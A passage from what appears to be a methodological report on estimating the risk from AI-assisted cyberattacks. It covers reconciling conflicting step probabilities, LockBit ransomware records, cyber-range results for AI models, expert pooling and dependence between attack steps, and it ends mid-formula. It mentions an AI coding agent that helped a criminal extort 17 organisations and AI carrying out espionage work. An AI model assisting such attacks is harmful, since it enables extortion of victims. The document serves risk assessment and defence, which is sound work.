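Placing the four types directly under the root would have made the decimal error obvious. The constraints put fraud as a whole at 0.46% and skimming alone at 1.72%, but the total can't be lower than one of its parts. Addition would also be the correct OR rule in that tree, because the report counts each case under only one type.

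The misplaced records also distort the what-if analysis that was meant to justify solving the tree. Suppose banks made cash trapping impossible and criminals didn't switch to another method. Based on the case counts, fraud would fall by about a third, but it falls by less than 1% in the records-only solution and by 5% in the closest fit. The feasible range runs from almost no reduction to 80%, which at least shows that this tree can't be used to estimate the reduction.

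Even the correct 4.6% is a yearly frequency per machine, not a probability of success per attempt. To convert it into a value for the tree, an analyst also needs the number of attempts.

### Successes per ransomware group

The ransomware scenario has an estimate of attempts, so the analyst can use the equation

successes per group per year = attempts per group per year × probability of success per attempt

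The model by Murray and colleagues implies 12.8 successes a year for each group of about ten people, based on 200 attempts with a 6.4% chance of technical success. The team's own incident data offer a way to check this estimate.

Much of the data on whole attacks concerns LockBit, which supplied ransomware to outside criminals, called affiliates, in return for a share of the ransom. LockBit hit more than 2,500 victims in four years and had about 190 affiliates, or about 3.3 successes per affiliate per year. If an affiliate is a group like the one in the scenario, 3.3 successes in 200 attempts is a success rate of 1.65%. If the probability for lateral movement is missing, it can be calculated from this rate. The probabilities of the other technical steps multiply to 9.8%, so lateral movement would have to succeed 1.65 / 9.8 = 17% of the time. The baseline estimate is 65%, with a range of 50%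 to 80%.

The answer depends heavily on whether an affiliate is one person or a group. Murray and colleagues say at the start of their calculations that an actor is an affiliate, meaning the whole group of about ten. But when they estimate attempts from past successes, they assume three to four successes a year for each person, or about 35 for a group. With 35 successes in 200 attempts, the success rate would be 17.5%, and the probability of lateral movement would have to be 178%, which is impossible.

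Their sources don't settle which reading is right. Two convicted LockBit affiliates had each carried out at least 12 attacks, one over three years and the other over two, which supports four to six a year per person. But prosecutors may have caught unusually active criminals. The other records count affiliates without saying how many people each one includes. About 75 affiliates used LockBit's portal in a period when LockBit made about 110 attacks in four months, or four to five a year per affiliate. For RansomHub, another large operation, the team estimated about six a year per affiliate by assuming that it had as many affiliates as LockBit once had.

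A compromise is possible. Elsewhere in the model, the team assumes 700 affiliates in total, of which 200 are groups of ten and 500 are one or two people. Together they make up around 3,000 people, or 4.3 per affiliate. If LockBit's affiliates had the same mix and successes were proportional to the number of people, a group of ten would have 7.7 successes a year. The readings compare as follows, all with 200 attempts:

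| Assumption | Successes per group | Success rate per attempt | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affiliate is a group of ten | 3.3 | 1.65% | 17% |
| An affiliate has 4.3 people on average | 7.7 | 3.8% | 39% |
| The team's model | 12.8 | 6.4% | 65% |
| Each person has 3.5 successes | 35 | 17.5% | 178% |

Murray and colleagues settle on 200 attempts a year without choosing between the readings, giving most weight to their estimate from staff time. This is sensible because their estimates from past successes and from the income a group needs both assume a success rate of about 10%, while the rate in the finished model is 6.4%. At 6.4%, the estimate from past successes rises from 350 to about 550, and the one from income rises from 400 to about 625. Reading the LockBit record per group instead gives only about 50 attempts. Both 50 and 550 fall outside the team's range of 75 to 500, so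 the model's success rate is consistent with the records only if the truth lies between the two readings or another input is wrong.

The impossible 178% doesn't prove that the per-person reading is wrong either, because it depends on the 200 attempts and on the values of all the other steps. If a group makes more than about 356 attempts a year, the probability of lateral movement drops below 100%, and with 500 it is 71%, well inside the baseline's range.

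The low figure of 3.3 is also doubtful because it assumes that all 190 affiliates were active for the full four years. If only half were active at any one time, each active affiliate had 6.6 successes a year. Worldwide, ransomware gangs claimed roughly 600 to 800 attacks a month, or 10 to 14 a year for each of the assumed 700 affiliates. This is close to the model's 12.8, although the number of affiliates is largely guesswork and the groups in the scenario are larger than average.

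The estimate also depends on which node the record is assigned to. The calculations above treat a LockBit victim as a technical success. If the 3.3 counted payments instead of victims, it would belong one step later in the chain, where the model has a probability of 1.9%. The estimate for lateral movement would then be 56%, which doesn't conflict with the baseline. Technical success is the better match because the LockBit figure counts victims, but many published counts don't make this distinction clear.

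### What a whole-attack record can narrow down

These examples adjust only the estimate for lateral movement because that was the step assumed to be missing. The other steps' probabilities are fixed, so any error in them, in the number of attempts or in the record affects that estimate. A result of 17% is therefore not evidence that networks are harder to move through than experts think.

Suppose instead that every step can vary within the range Murray and colleagues gave it, and that the success rate must be 1.65%. Lateral movement can still take any value from 50% to 80%. For example, it can stay at 65% if initial access falls to 38%, execution to 32% and privilege escalation to 45%, all of which are within their ranges. The record doesn't narrow the range of any step, but it rules out most combinations of values.

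For the baseline risk, that may be all the analyst needs. Yearly harm is the number of groups times successes per group times harm per success, so neither the attempts nor the steps have to appear:

10 groups × 3.3 successes × $815,000 = $27 million

With 35 successes per group, the result is $285 million. The team's estimate of about $102 million lies between this and the lower result. A better record of how many attacks a group completes would improve the baseline more than another round of estimates for lateral movement. The analyst needs the individual steps to estimate what AI changes, since AI may help with some and not others.

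### Linking the baseline and the AI-assisted tree

LockBit's attacks between 2020 and early 2024 involved little AI. Data about their victims can constrain the baseline, but using the same data to constrain the AI-assisted tree would fix the success rate at its old value, which assumes that AI doesn't change it.

The error can be hard to spot when a step's probability is missing. Suppose the baseline success rate for the whole attack is 6.4%, there is no estimate for the execution step, and AI raises the combined probability of the other steps by a factor of 1.32, from 12.8% to 16.9%. The baseline figures imply that execution succeeds 50% of the time. If an analyst also sets the AI-assisted success rate to 6.4%, the implied probability of execution has to fall to 38% to cancel the uplift in the other steps, which makes it look as if AI made execution harder.

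The old record is still useful if the analyst solves the two trees together. It applies only to the baseline, but other constraints link each baseline step to the same step in the AI-assisted tree. One constraint in this example is that AI doesn't make execution less likely to succeed. The record fixes the baseline probability of successful execution at 50%, so the AI-assisted probability must be between 50% and 100%. The AI-assisted attack then succeeds between 8.4% and 16.9% of the time, an uplift of 1.32 to 2.6 times. Without the record, the uplift had a lower bound but no useful upper bound.

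The quality of the record affects the estimate of uplift more than the estimate of AI-assisted risk. If the baseline success rate is 1.65% instead of 6.4%, execution succeeds only 13% of the time in the baseline, and AI could raise the attack's success rate by as much as a factor of 10. The highest feasible AI-assisted success rate is still 16.9%, because that figure assumes execution always works. A regulator that limits total risk can therefore use a poorer record than a regulator that limits uplift.

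Before linking two trees, the analyst has to make sure that nodes with the same name mean the same thing. Gadyatskaya and Mauw wrote rules for this to compare trees of the same threat from different years. Two trees are consistent if they have the same root, every other shared node has the same parent in both, and every shared node that has children in both has the same type of gate. A leaf in one tree may have children in the other, so an analyst can keep lateral movement as a single step in the baseline and split it in the AI-assisted tree.

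AI can also change a gate's type. If attackers had time for only one route in the baseline and AI gives them time for two, a CHOICE gate becomes an OR gate, and the trees are no longer consistent by these rules. The analyst can still compare the roots and the individual routes, but a constraint on the changed node would have to account for both the new gate and any change in the routes' probabilities.

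The simplest link between the two trees is that a step AI doesn't affect should have the same value in both. The published results of Murray and colleagues show why this is worth enforcing. They collected no estimates of AI's effect on discovery, collection, command and control, or exfiltration. Yet with the AI of October 2025, the most likely value rises from the baseline's 85% to 91% for exfiltration and falls from 85% to 81% for discovery. The differences presumably come from fitting curves to the baseline ranges. Multiplying the most likely values of the four steps gives an uplift of 5% that no expert predicted.

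Another constraint is that stronger AI should help at least as much as weaker AI. The simulated experts' values violate it for both execution and the chance that the victim pays, which falls from 34% to 30%. A solver would flag both violations. It is less certain that AI always helps compared with no AI, so that constraint should be soft, because those experts argued that AI sometimes misleads skilled attackers.

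Some data belong only in the AI-assisted tree, such as an AI system's success rate against a simulated network with no security team. That rate is an upper limit on the same system's success rate against the same network with defenders present. The limit is useful when it is low, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of Thesis9's attempts, so its limit is close to 100% and rules out almost nothing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the AI Security Institute's hardest range, so its limit is low, but only for that network and for AI working without human help.

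New incident records usually belong in neither tree, because some of the attackers used AI and others didn't. They constrain the average of the two:

overall success rate = share without AI × baseline rate + share with AI × AI-assisted rate

If the baseline rate is 6.4%, half of all attempts now use AI and 9% of attempts succeed overall, the AI-assisted rate is 11.6%. If the share using AI could be anything from a quarter to three quarters, the AI-assisted rate could be anything from 9.9% to 16.8%. The calculation assumes that attackers who use AI would otherwise have been as successful as those who don't. If the most skilled groups adopted AI first, some of the difference is due to their skill, and the calculation overstates the effect of AI.

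## Resolving contradictory estimates

Before adjusting any number, the analyst should check whether the estimates describe the same event under the same conditions. This check resolves many apparent contradictions. For example, success rates of 6.4% and 9% for the same kind of attack can both be correct if the first describes attackers without AI and the second describes a mixture of attackers with and without it.

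Two correct estimates can differ because one is a median and the other a mean. For their small-business scenario, Murray and colleagues found an average ransom payment of $106,000 in a survey by the security firm Sophos, and a mean of about $550,000 reported by Coveware, which handles ransomware incidents. They concluded that Sophos probably meant the median, which a few very large payments hardly affect. When they converted it to a mean, using the ratio of mean to median from an earlier survey of ransom demands, they also got about $550,000.

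Two sources estimate that 30% of victims pay, but Sophos puts the share at 56% or more, possibly because it asked each company about its most serious attack. This contradiction can stay unresolved because using 56% instead of 30% raises the expected harm per successful attack by only 18%, from $815,000 to $958,000, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of attempts.

### Two success rates for taking over a network

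*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common capability limits for AI developers. Its cyber model contains two success rates for taking over a company's network, 60% and 8.4%. The 60% comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completing 6 of 10 runs on a 32-step cyber range, and the 8.4% comes from multiplying step probabilities. The paper calls these "estimates of the same quantity" and leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question.

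Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The exact 95% confidence interval for six successes in ten runs is 26% to 88%. If the true rate were 8.4%, only about one in 18,000 sets of ten runs would include six or more successes.

But the two figures describe different attacks. The step probabilities come from the ransomware baseline by Murray and colleagues, in which criminals without AI have to break in and finish by locking the victim's files. On the range, an AI agent started from a fixed entry point and tried to take over the network. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed a ransomware profile for a different kind of attack, and treat the 8.4% as a placeholder. They also left out two of the baseline's steps, discovery and command and control. Making the corrections one after another gives:

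| Correction | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Seven steps, as published | 8.4% |
| Add discovery and command and control | 6.4% |
| Start after the break-in | 10.7% |
| Use estimates for strong AI instead of no AI | 17% |
| Leave out locking the files | 20% |

The estimates for strong AI are the simulated experts' values for a system that solves the hardest benchmark tasks the team chose. The final 20% is below the range's interval of 26% to 88%, but small errors could explain the gap. If each of the seven remaining steps were 3.5% more likely to succeed (73.5% instead of 71% for lateral movement, for example), the result would reach 26%. The experts' ranges for most steps are far wider than that.

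Reaching 60% would take larger changes. Differences in defence could explain some of them, since the step probabilities allow for antivirus software, detection tools and staff who sometimes respond to an alert, and an attack is easier on a test network where nobody responds.

### What ten runs can show

The 60% also depends on which model the testers used and how much computing they allowed. Anterola and colleagues list these results for the same range, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per run. The intervals are exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts:

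| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Anterola and colleagues give a success rate below 5% for both Opus models. The runs don't establish this, because ruling out a rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes about 60 failures in a row. The results for Opus 4.6 are even compatible with the disputed 8.4%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten runs 42% of the time. An analyst who had compared the step estimate with the range in February would have found no contradiction.

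Mythos Preview completed three of ten runs in an earlier evaluation and six of ten in a later one. The difference could be due to chance. If the underlying success rate were the same in both evaluations, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. Anterola and colleagues use the six-in-ten result because it is more recent.

The average of 22 steps probably belongs to the earlier evaluation. Ten runs averaging 22 steps total 220 steps. If six runs were complete, at 32 steps each, they account for 192, and the other four averaged only 7 steps. If three were complete, the other seven averaged about 18 steps, close to the 19.5 for GPT-5.5's failed runs. An analyst who combined the average with the count of six complete runs to estimate where Mythos Preview gets stuck could therefore be mixing figures from two sets of runs.

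A larger computing budget also raises the success rate. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off, so a cyber-range result without a stated budget is hard to compare with others.

Newer models have already made the 60% out of date as a measure of what AI can do. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of Thesis9's attempts, which gives an exact interval of 74% to 100%. If the analyst treated this result and the 8.4% as estimates of the same quantity, the gap would now be about twelvefold, even though there is no new evidence about criminals without AI.

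### A contradiction that remains

The same paper contains a conflict that different conditions don't explain so easily. In their baseline without AI, Anterola and colleagues assume that 50% of attempts at ransomware or network takeover against large companies succeed. This is the type of attack for which they multiplied the steps and got 8.4%, and neither figure includes AI. Comparing their other baseline rates with the products of their steps reveals a pattern:

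| Attack | Uncertain steps | Product of the steps | Baseline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for login details | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Redirected invoices | 3 | 17% | 17% |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 6 | 3.7% | 20% |
| Network takeover | 7 | 8.4% | 50% |
| Attack through unknown vulnerabilities | 7 | 1.4% | 20% |
| National-scale compromise | 7 | 0.4% | 10% |

Only the short chains match their baseline rates. For smaller firms, part of the difference may come from the last step, where the 30% looks like the chance that the victim pays, whereas the last step for network takeover is locking the files. A more general explanation is that modestly pessimistic estimates for each step compound over a long chain. The seven steps of the takeover have a geometric mean probability of about 70%, while a mean of 91% would give the baseline rate of 50%.

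The other possible explanation is that the two rates count different attempts. Anterola and colleagues chose baseline values that add up to an outside estimate of global cybercrime losses, which constrains the number of successes but not the success rate. They assume that 25,000 of 50,000 takeover attempts a year succeed, but 300,000 attempts with a success rate of 8.4% would produce about as many successes.

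The choice of how to define an attempt doesn't affect the baseline risk, but it greatly affects uplift. An AI-assisted success rate of 60% is 1.2 times a baseline of 50%, but 7 times a baseline of 8.4%. The analyst can resolve this by choosing one definition and discarding or converting any figure that uses another, but not by averaging the figures.

### Dropping a statement

If the definitions match but the numbers still conflict, an analyst can relax the soft constraints (data and expert statements) in either of two ways offered by Buldas and colleagues.

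One way to resolve a contradiction is to drop statements until the rest are consistent. A constraint solver can help by finding a conflict set, a group of statements that can't all be true. In the cash-machine tree, the conflict set had three statements: card trapping has a probability of 0.94%, cash trapping has a probability of 1.50%, and the two are equally likely. Removing any one of them ends the conflict. Buldas and colleagues warn that the conflict set doesn't show which statement is wrong, and that the mistake may be in a related statement outside it. In their own tree, the most serious error was the misplaced decimal point in the record for fraud as a whole, and that record isn't in the set.

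Their program then adds the soft constraints one at a time and rejects any that conflicts with those already accepted. The outcome depends on the order. The program dropped the record for cash trapping, but if it had taken the statements in the order the paper lists them, it would have kept both records and rejected the claim that they are equal.

The description of the algorithm promises the largest possible set of consistent statements, but adding them one at a time doesn't guarantee this. Take the small bank-account tree, where the theft takes as long as the quicker of two routes, and suppose there are three statements:

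- The theft takes five days.
- Hacking the account takes three days.
- The cash-machine route takes four days.

If the program starts with the five-day estimate for the theft, it has to reject the other two statements. If it starts with the statement about either route, it keeps both route statements. Neither set can take another statement without a contradiction, but only the second is the largest consistent set.

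With few statements, the program can try every combination. The cash-machine tree has 13 soft constraints, so there are 8,192 possible sets. It makes more sense to weight each statement by its reliability and look for the consistent set with the greatest total weight than to look for the largest consistent set. For example, the two statements about routes may be guesses by the same expert, while the five-day figure may come from years of bank records. A simpler option is to enter the most trusted statements first, so that the order reflects a deliberate choice.

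### Moving the numbers as little as possible

The other method keeps every statement but loosens some of them. The program minimizes the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences. In the cash-machine tree, it spread the change almost equally across the three conflicting statements by raising card trapping from 0.94% to 1.13%, lowering cash trapping from 1.50% to 1.31%, and allowing the two to differ by the remaining 0.18 percentage points.

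This is a sensible compromise if all three are equally doubtful. But the records are counts of about 17 and 27 cases, which vary by chance. If the two kinds of trapping were equally common, 44 cases would split at least this unevenly about one time in six. The records therefore don't contradict the claim of equality, provided the claim is about the underlying rates. The solver reported a contradiction because it treated the counts as exact probabilities. Assuming equal rates, the best estimate for both is 22 cases in 1,800 machine-years, or 1.2%.

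Absolute differences are a poor measure for small probabilities. Buldas and colleagues suggest that an analyst might accept a discrepancy of less than 0.01. For card trapping, which has a recorded probability of 0.0094, this would allow anything from zero to about twice that value. The same discrepancy would hardly matter for a step with a probability of 0.7.

For larger conflicts, the choice of distance can determine the answer. If 60% and 8.4% really were estimates of the same quantity, the value halfway between them would depend on what the analyst measures:

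| Measure of distance | Calculation | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | (0.60 + 0.084) / 2 | 34% |
| Ratio of probabilities | √(0.60 × 0.084) | 22% |
| Ratio of odds | √(1.5 × 0.092) = 0.37, converted to a probability | 27% |

The absolute measure multiplies the smaller estimate by four but reduces the larger one by less than half. Using ratios changes both by a factor of 2.7. This suits a chain of steps, because the chain's probability is proportional to each step's probability. However, the answer then depends on whether the analyst records successes or failures. The failure rates are 40% and 91.6%, and the same method combines them into 61%, which implies a success rate of 39% instead of 22%. Odds avoid this problem because swapping success and failure only inverts them, and they also keep the result between 0 and 100%.

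None of these measures accounts for how much evidence supports each number. A value from 1,000 trials should move less than a value from ten, so the analyst should divide each difference by the uncertainty of the estimate before squaring and summing.

### Averaging experts

Analysts usually combine experts' estimates by pooling them, which means taking a weighted average. Linear pooling averages the probabilities and gives 34% for the example above. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds and gives 27%.

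The difference is larger when each expert gives a range. A linear pool of one expert who expects 5% to 12% and another who expects 30% to 80% has two peaks, so the disagreement stays visible. A logarithmic pool multiplies the two distributions and favours values that both experts consider possible, which may be values that neither considers likely. It also gives every expert a veto. If one of nine experts says a step is impossible, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever the others think, while the linear pool falls by at most about 11 percentage points.

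The simulation by Murray and colleagues amounts to a linear pool with equal weights. Each run uses a single expert, so the simulation averages the experts' complete results rather than their estimates for each step, which can change the answer. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 90% probability and another gives each 30%. Their results for the two steps together are 81% and 9%, which average 45%. Averaging the estimates for each step first gives 60% per step, or 36% for both.

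For quantities without an upper limit, a linear pool is sensitive to high outliers. If eight experts expect 15 ransomware groups and the ninth expects 150, the ordinary average doubles to 30. The geometric mean is 19, and the median stays at 15. A low outlier has much less influence. If the ninth expert expects 3 instead, the ordinary average falls to 13.7. The median isn't always better, because the ninth expert may know something that the others don't.

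Pooling can also count the same evidence twice. Murray and colleagues give three estimates of yearly attempts per group (150, 350 and 400), which average 300, but the two higher ones rest on the same assumed success rate. Treating those two as a single source with a value of 375 lowers the average to about 260. The team chose 200, which is equivalent to giving the 150 estimate, based on staff time, a weight of 78% and the combined source the rest.

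### Weighting experts by accuracy

Equal weights are hard to justify if some experts are much better than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. Over 20 questions, about one true value should fall below an expert's 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th. The analyst scores experts on how closely they match this pattern and on how narrow their ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but it drops to zero if too many true values fall outside the expert's ranges.

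A ten-question test would catch most experts who are badly overconfident, but it couldn't rank the good ones. An expert whose 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated would still miss two or more answers in 26% of such tests, compared with 95% for an expert whose ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time.

The nine experts in the ransomware study answered no such questions, so there is no basis for giving them different weights. The team compared experts' ranges with their distance from the group average, but this can't replace a test because it favors experts who agree with the group, and the whole group may be wrong.

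Good seed questions for AI misuse are difficult to find. An expert who knows last year's ransomware statistics may still be bad at predicting how AI changes them. Cyber ranges could supply questions, because new results appear often. Before each model release, the analyst could ask experts how many of ten runs the new model will complete. This tests their judgement of AI capabilities, but not of how criminals will use them. Simulated experts could answer hundreds of seed questions cheaply, as long as the correct answers became available only after the training data of the model simulating them ended.

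### Modelling the errors of each source

Bayesian methods can combine sources of different kinds if the analyst states how each might be wrong. Suppose the analyst wants the chance that an AI-assisted attacker who is already inside a small firm's network takes it over and removes the data. The corrected steps give 20%, and the range gives 60%. The analyst converts both to log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) and weights each by the inverse of its variance:

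combined log-odds = (L₁/V₁ + L₂/V₂) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂)

An error factor of 4 on the odds seems reasonable for the steps and corresponds to a variance of 0.71. For the range, the variance from having only ten runs is about 1/6 + 1/4 = 0.42.

| Source | Log-odds | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | –1.39 | 0.71 |
| Range, at face value | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Range, corrected for defenders | –1.20 | 0.86 |

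If the cyber-range result is taken at face value, it gets more weight than the step-based estimate, and the combined estimate is 44%. But this assumes that an attack on the cyber range is as difficult as one on a real firm. The last row shows the result if the odds of success are five times as high on the cyber range as against a real firm. The five is a guess, so it has an error factor of 3. With this adjustment, the combined estimate falls to 21%, with a 90% interval of about 9% to 43%.

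The estimate depends heavily on the guess about defenders. If the odds were 20 times as high on the range, rather than five times, the estimate would be 13%. Even thousands of runs would reduce the variance of the corrected range result only to 0.45, because the remaining uncertainty is about how the range differs from a real network. Running the same model on the same network with and without a security team would reduce that uncertainty.

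The formula also assumes that the sources' errors are independent. If the experts who estimated the steps had seen the range results, the analyst would be counting some evidence twice, and the combined interval would be too narrow.

### Experts who contradict the baseline or themselves

One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline. If the expert overlooked the baseline, the estimate is a mistake, and the best remedy is to ask the expert to reconsider it.

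But the expert may have considered the baseline too high. Suppose the shared baseline is 9 groups, and the expert expects 3 with AI but would have said 2 without it. AI then appears to cut the number of groups by two thirds, although the expert expects it to raise the number by half. Pooling the 3 with the other experts' values would therefore count a prediction of uplift as evidence against it. To avoid this, the analyst should also ask each expert for their own baseline, and pool the ratios of the with-AI values to these baselines separately from the baselines themselves.

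Another expert gave the same value for one factor at every level of AI capability. This breaks the pattern in the other answers but isn't a contradiction. Someone who thinks criminal contacts limit the number of groups has no reason to expect more of them when AI gets better at hacking.

The simulated experts are harder to defend because they sometimes predicted less uplift from stronger AI. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The language model's estimates may have depended on how relevant the described task was to the attack step, or they may have reflected the tasks' difficulty more accurately than the team's ranking did. The human experts' totals rose steadily with task difficulty, but the experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give rising numbers.

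Comparing only the most likely values can make estimates look more contradictory than they are. With stronger AI, the most likely value for execution falls from 61% to 60%, but the 5th percentile rises from 10% to 23%. The experts now consider very low values less likely, so the average may well have risen. The chance that the victim pays shows a small but real reversal, because the most likely value falls from 34% to 30% and both ends of the range also fall slightly.

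The smallest change that removes the reversal is to set both values for payment to 32%. This satisfies the rule that stronger AI should help at least as much as weaker AI, but it hides the reason for the reversal. The analyst could first repeat the questions with all the tasks in one prompt, as the human experts saw them, and again with only the tasks' difficulty given and their descriptions removed. If the reversal disappears without the descriptions, the topics of the tasks probably caused it. If it remains, the analyst should doubt the model's estimates for that step more generally.

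### When to keep both estimates

Some estimates contradict each other because they rest on different accounts of the facts, and the true value is then unlikely to lie between them. The LockBit records imply about $27 million in yearly harm if an affiliate is a group of ten, and $285 million if each member of the group has as many successes as an affiliate. A mixture of groups and individuals is possible, but an analyst who has ruled it out shouldn't report the midpoint, $156 million, as the most likely value, because it fits neither account.

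If the two accounts are equally likely, the $156 million is the expected harm, and a regulator whose limit applies to expected harm needs this number. If the lower figure has a 90% chance of being right, the expected harm is $53 million. The geometric mean of the two figures, $88 million, isn't the expected harm in either case. A geometric mean is useful for combining noisy measurements of one quantity, but expected harm requires an arithmetic mean weighted by how likely each account is.

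Keeping both estimates also shows what to investigate next. With a limit of $20 million or $300 million, both estimates lead to the same decision, so the analyst doesn't need to resolve the contradiction. With a limit of $100 million, the decision depends on how many people work behind each affiliate account. Investigators with access to a gang's internal records may be able to find out, but more estimates of the individual attack steps would not answer the question.

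## When the steps are not independent

Multiplying step probabilities can give a badly wrong answer even when every one of them is correct. Take an attack with five steps and two kinds of attacker, who make equal numbers of attempts. Skilled attackers succeed at any given step 90% of the time and unskilled attackers 10% of the time, so each step has an average success rate of 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁵ = 3.1%. But skilled attackers complete all five steps 59% of the time and unskilled attackers almost never do, so the true success rate is

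(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 = 29.5%

For any one attacker, the steps are independent. Across all attackers they aren't, because someone who succeeds at the first step is probably skilled and will probably succeed at the next one too. The unskilled attackers drop out early:

| Step | Skilled share of the attackers who reach it | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
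| 4 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

The values in the last column multiply to 29.5%. Multiplication is therefore correct if each value describes the attackers who completed all the earlier steps. The source of the data determines which attackers a value describes. Investigators who studied only the break-ins that reached step 5 would find a success rate of 90%, while testers who set step 5 as a separate task for a random sample of attackers would find 50%.

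The error in estimated uplift can be just as large. Suppose AI raises the unskilled attackers' chance at each step from 10% to 50% and does nothing for the skilled ones. The true success rate rises only from 29.5% to 31.1%, because an unskilled attacker still completes all five steps only 3% of the time. The product of the average step probabilities rises from 3.1% to 16.8%, an apparent uplift of more than fivefold.

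Real attackers in a single scenario should differ less than this, since Murray and colleagues define each scenario for one level of actor. If half the attackers succeeded at each step 70% of the time and the other half 50%, the true rate of success across all steps would be 10.0%, while multiplying the average rates for each step would give 7.8%.

Under an OR gate, the error makes the estimate too high instead of too low. If the same two kinds of attacker can try two routes, each with an average success rate of 50%, the usual rule gives a 75% chance that at least one route works. The true figure is 59%, because attackers who fail by one route are mostly unskilled and tend to fail by the other too. A leaf that appears in two branches is the extreme case, because both copies always succeed or fail together.

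### Is the previous step enough?

In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues asked experts to condition each tactic's probability only on the tactic before it. They reason that this should give the same overall probability as conditioning on every earlier tactic, because an attack fails if any tactic fails.

The two-attacker example shows that the reasoning is incomplete. There, too, the attack fails if any step fails. Both of any two steps succeed in 41% of attempts, so the chance of success at one step given success at the previous one is 41 / 50 = 82%. Conditioning only on the previous step gives

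0.5 × 0.82⁴ = 22.6%

instead of 29.5%. The 82% is too low for the later steps because it includes attackers who succeeded at the previous step after failing an earlier one, and many of those are unskilled.

The shortcut works if success at a step implies success at all the earlier ones, as it does when nobody can attempt a step without completing everything before it. In that case, anyone who has completed step 3 has also completed steps 1 and 2, so mentioning those steps adds no information.

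Ransomware meets this condition only in part. A gang can't remove data from a network it never entered, but it may spread to other machines without having explored the network properly. Murray and colleagues also note that attackers need not carry out the tactics in the order their model lists them. It would be safer to ask the experts about attackers who have completed all the steps listed so far. They would still give only one number per step.

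Anterola and colleagues define each step's probability as conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and correctly point out that multiplying these probabilities needs no further assumption. They also acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages. This is a weakness in the values they used rather than in the formula, because probabilities that met their definition would already include that correlation.

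An analyst can test whether an expert has taken dependence into account by asking what share of all attackers who start could complete a late step, and what share of those who reach it could. An expert who gives the same answer to both questions either thinks the steps are independent or hasn't considered the difference.

### How AI ties the steps together

AI makes the steps more dependent on each other because an attacker can use the same system for many of them. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who, in 2025, used one AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. The agent helped with everything from finding targets to writing ransom notes. In an espionage campaign reported later that year, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. If the AI in such an attack can't handle the victim's network, or the developer closes the account, many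 steps fail for the same reason.

How much this matters depends on how much AI changes each step. Suppose half of all ransomware attempts use the strongest AI that Murray and colleagues considered and the other half use none. With the simulated experts' estimates, the chances of technical success are 13.2% and 6.4%, which average 9.8%. Averaging each step's probability before multiplying gives 9.3%. The difference is small because AI raises the probability of success at each step only moderately in these estimates. It would be much larger for amateurs who can do almost nothing alone but can complete most steps with an autonomous agent, as in the two-attacker example.

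Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning the steps on benchmark scores captures some of the dependence. It does when the scores are uncertain, because a higher score raises the probabilities of several steps at once. But for their main results they fix the scores at a chosen level, so the scores can't make steps succeed or fail together. The model also omits differences in skill between gangs and in security between victims. An analyst who leaves the scores uncertain should also treat the two benchmark scores as correlated, because a system that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on the other.

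Safeguards are another source of dependence. Suppose AI does all five steps of an attack, each with a 90% chance of success, and safeguards stop 30% of attackers. Applying the safeguards separately at each step gives an overall chance of success of (0.9 × 0.7)⁵ = 9.9%. If attackers who get past the safeguards once can do so throughout the attack, the chance is 0.7 × 0.9⁵ = 41%. The same applies to a victim's detection system when it monitors several steps and has the same blind spot at each. Treating every step as a new chance to stop the attacker overstates the protection that layered defences provide.

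Retries, which AI makes easier, also help less when attackers differ in skill. In the two-attacker example, if each attempt had an independent 29.5% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 83% of the time. The true figure is 49%, because the unskilled attackers keep failing. Retrying individual steps helps them more than repeating the whole attack, provided they fail through bad luck rather than lack of ability. Ten tries at each step would then raise their chance of passing it from 10% to 65%, and their chance of completing all five steps from almost zero to 12%.

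### How engineers handle common causes

Engineers have long had the same problem with machinery. In an ordinary fault tree, all basic events are independent unless the same event appears more than once, according to *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015). But a flood can disable a pump and its backup together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such shared causes can defeat the purpose of having a backup. They credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the problem, beginning with a 1975 American reactor safety study.

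If engineers can name the shared cause, they can add it to the tree as a separate event. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes software that does this, using the example of a burst engine whose debris damages several parts of an aircraft. The user gives the burst a probability and lists the faults it can trigger, and the software treats all other faults as independent. For an AI-assisted attack, the shared event could be "the AI can handle this network". Each step then needs two probabilities, one for when the event occurs and one for when it doesn't. The analyst calculates the probability of the whole attack in each case and averages the results, as in the two-attacker example.

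When the causes are too numerous or too poorly understood to list, engineers often use the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failure rate into independent failures and failures that affect the whole group:

total failure rate = independent rate + common-cause rate

β = common-cause rate / total failure rate

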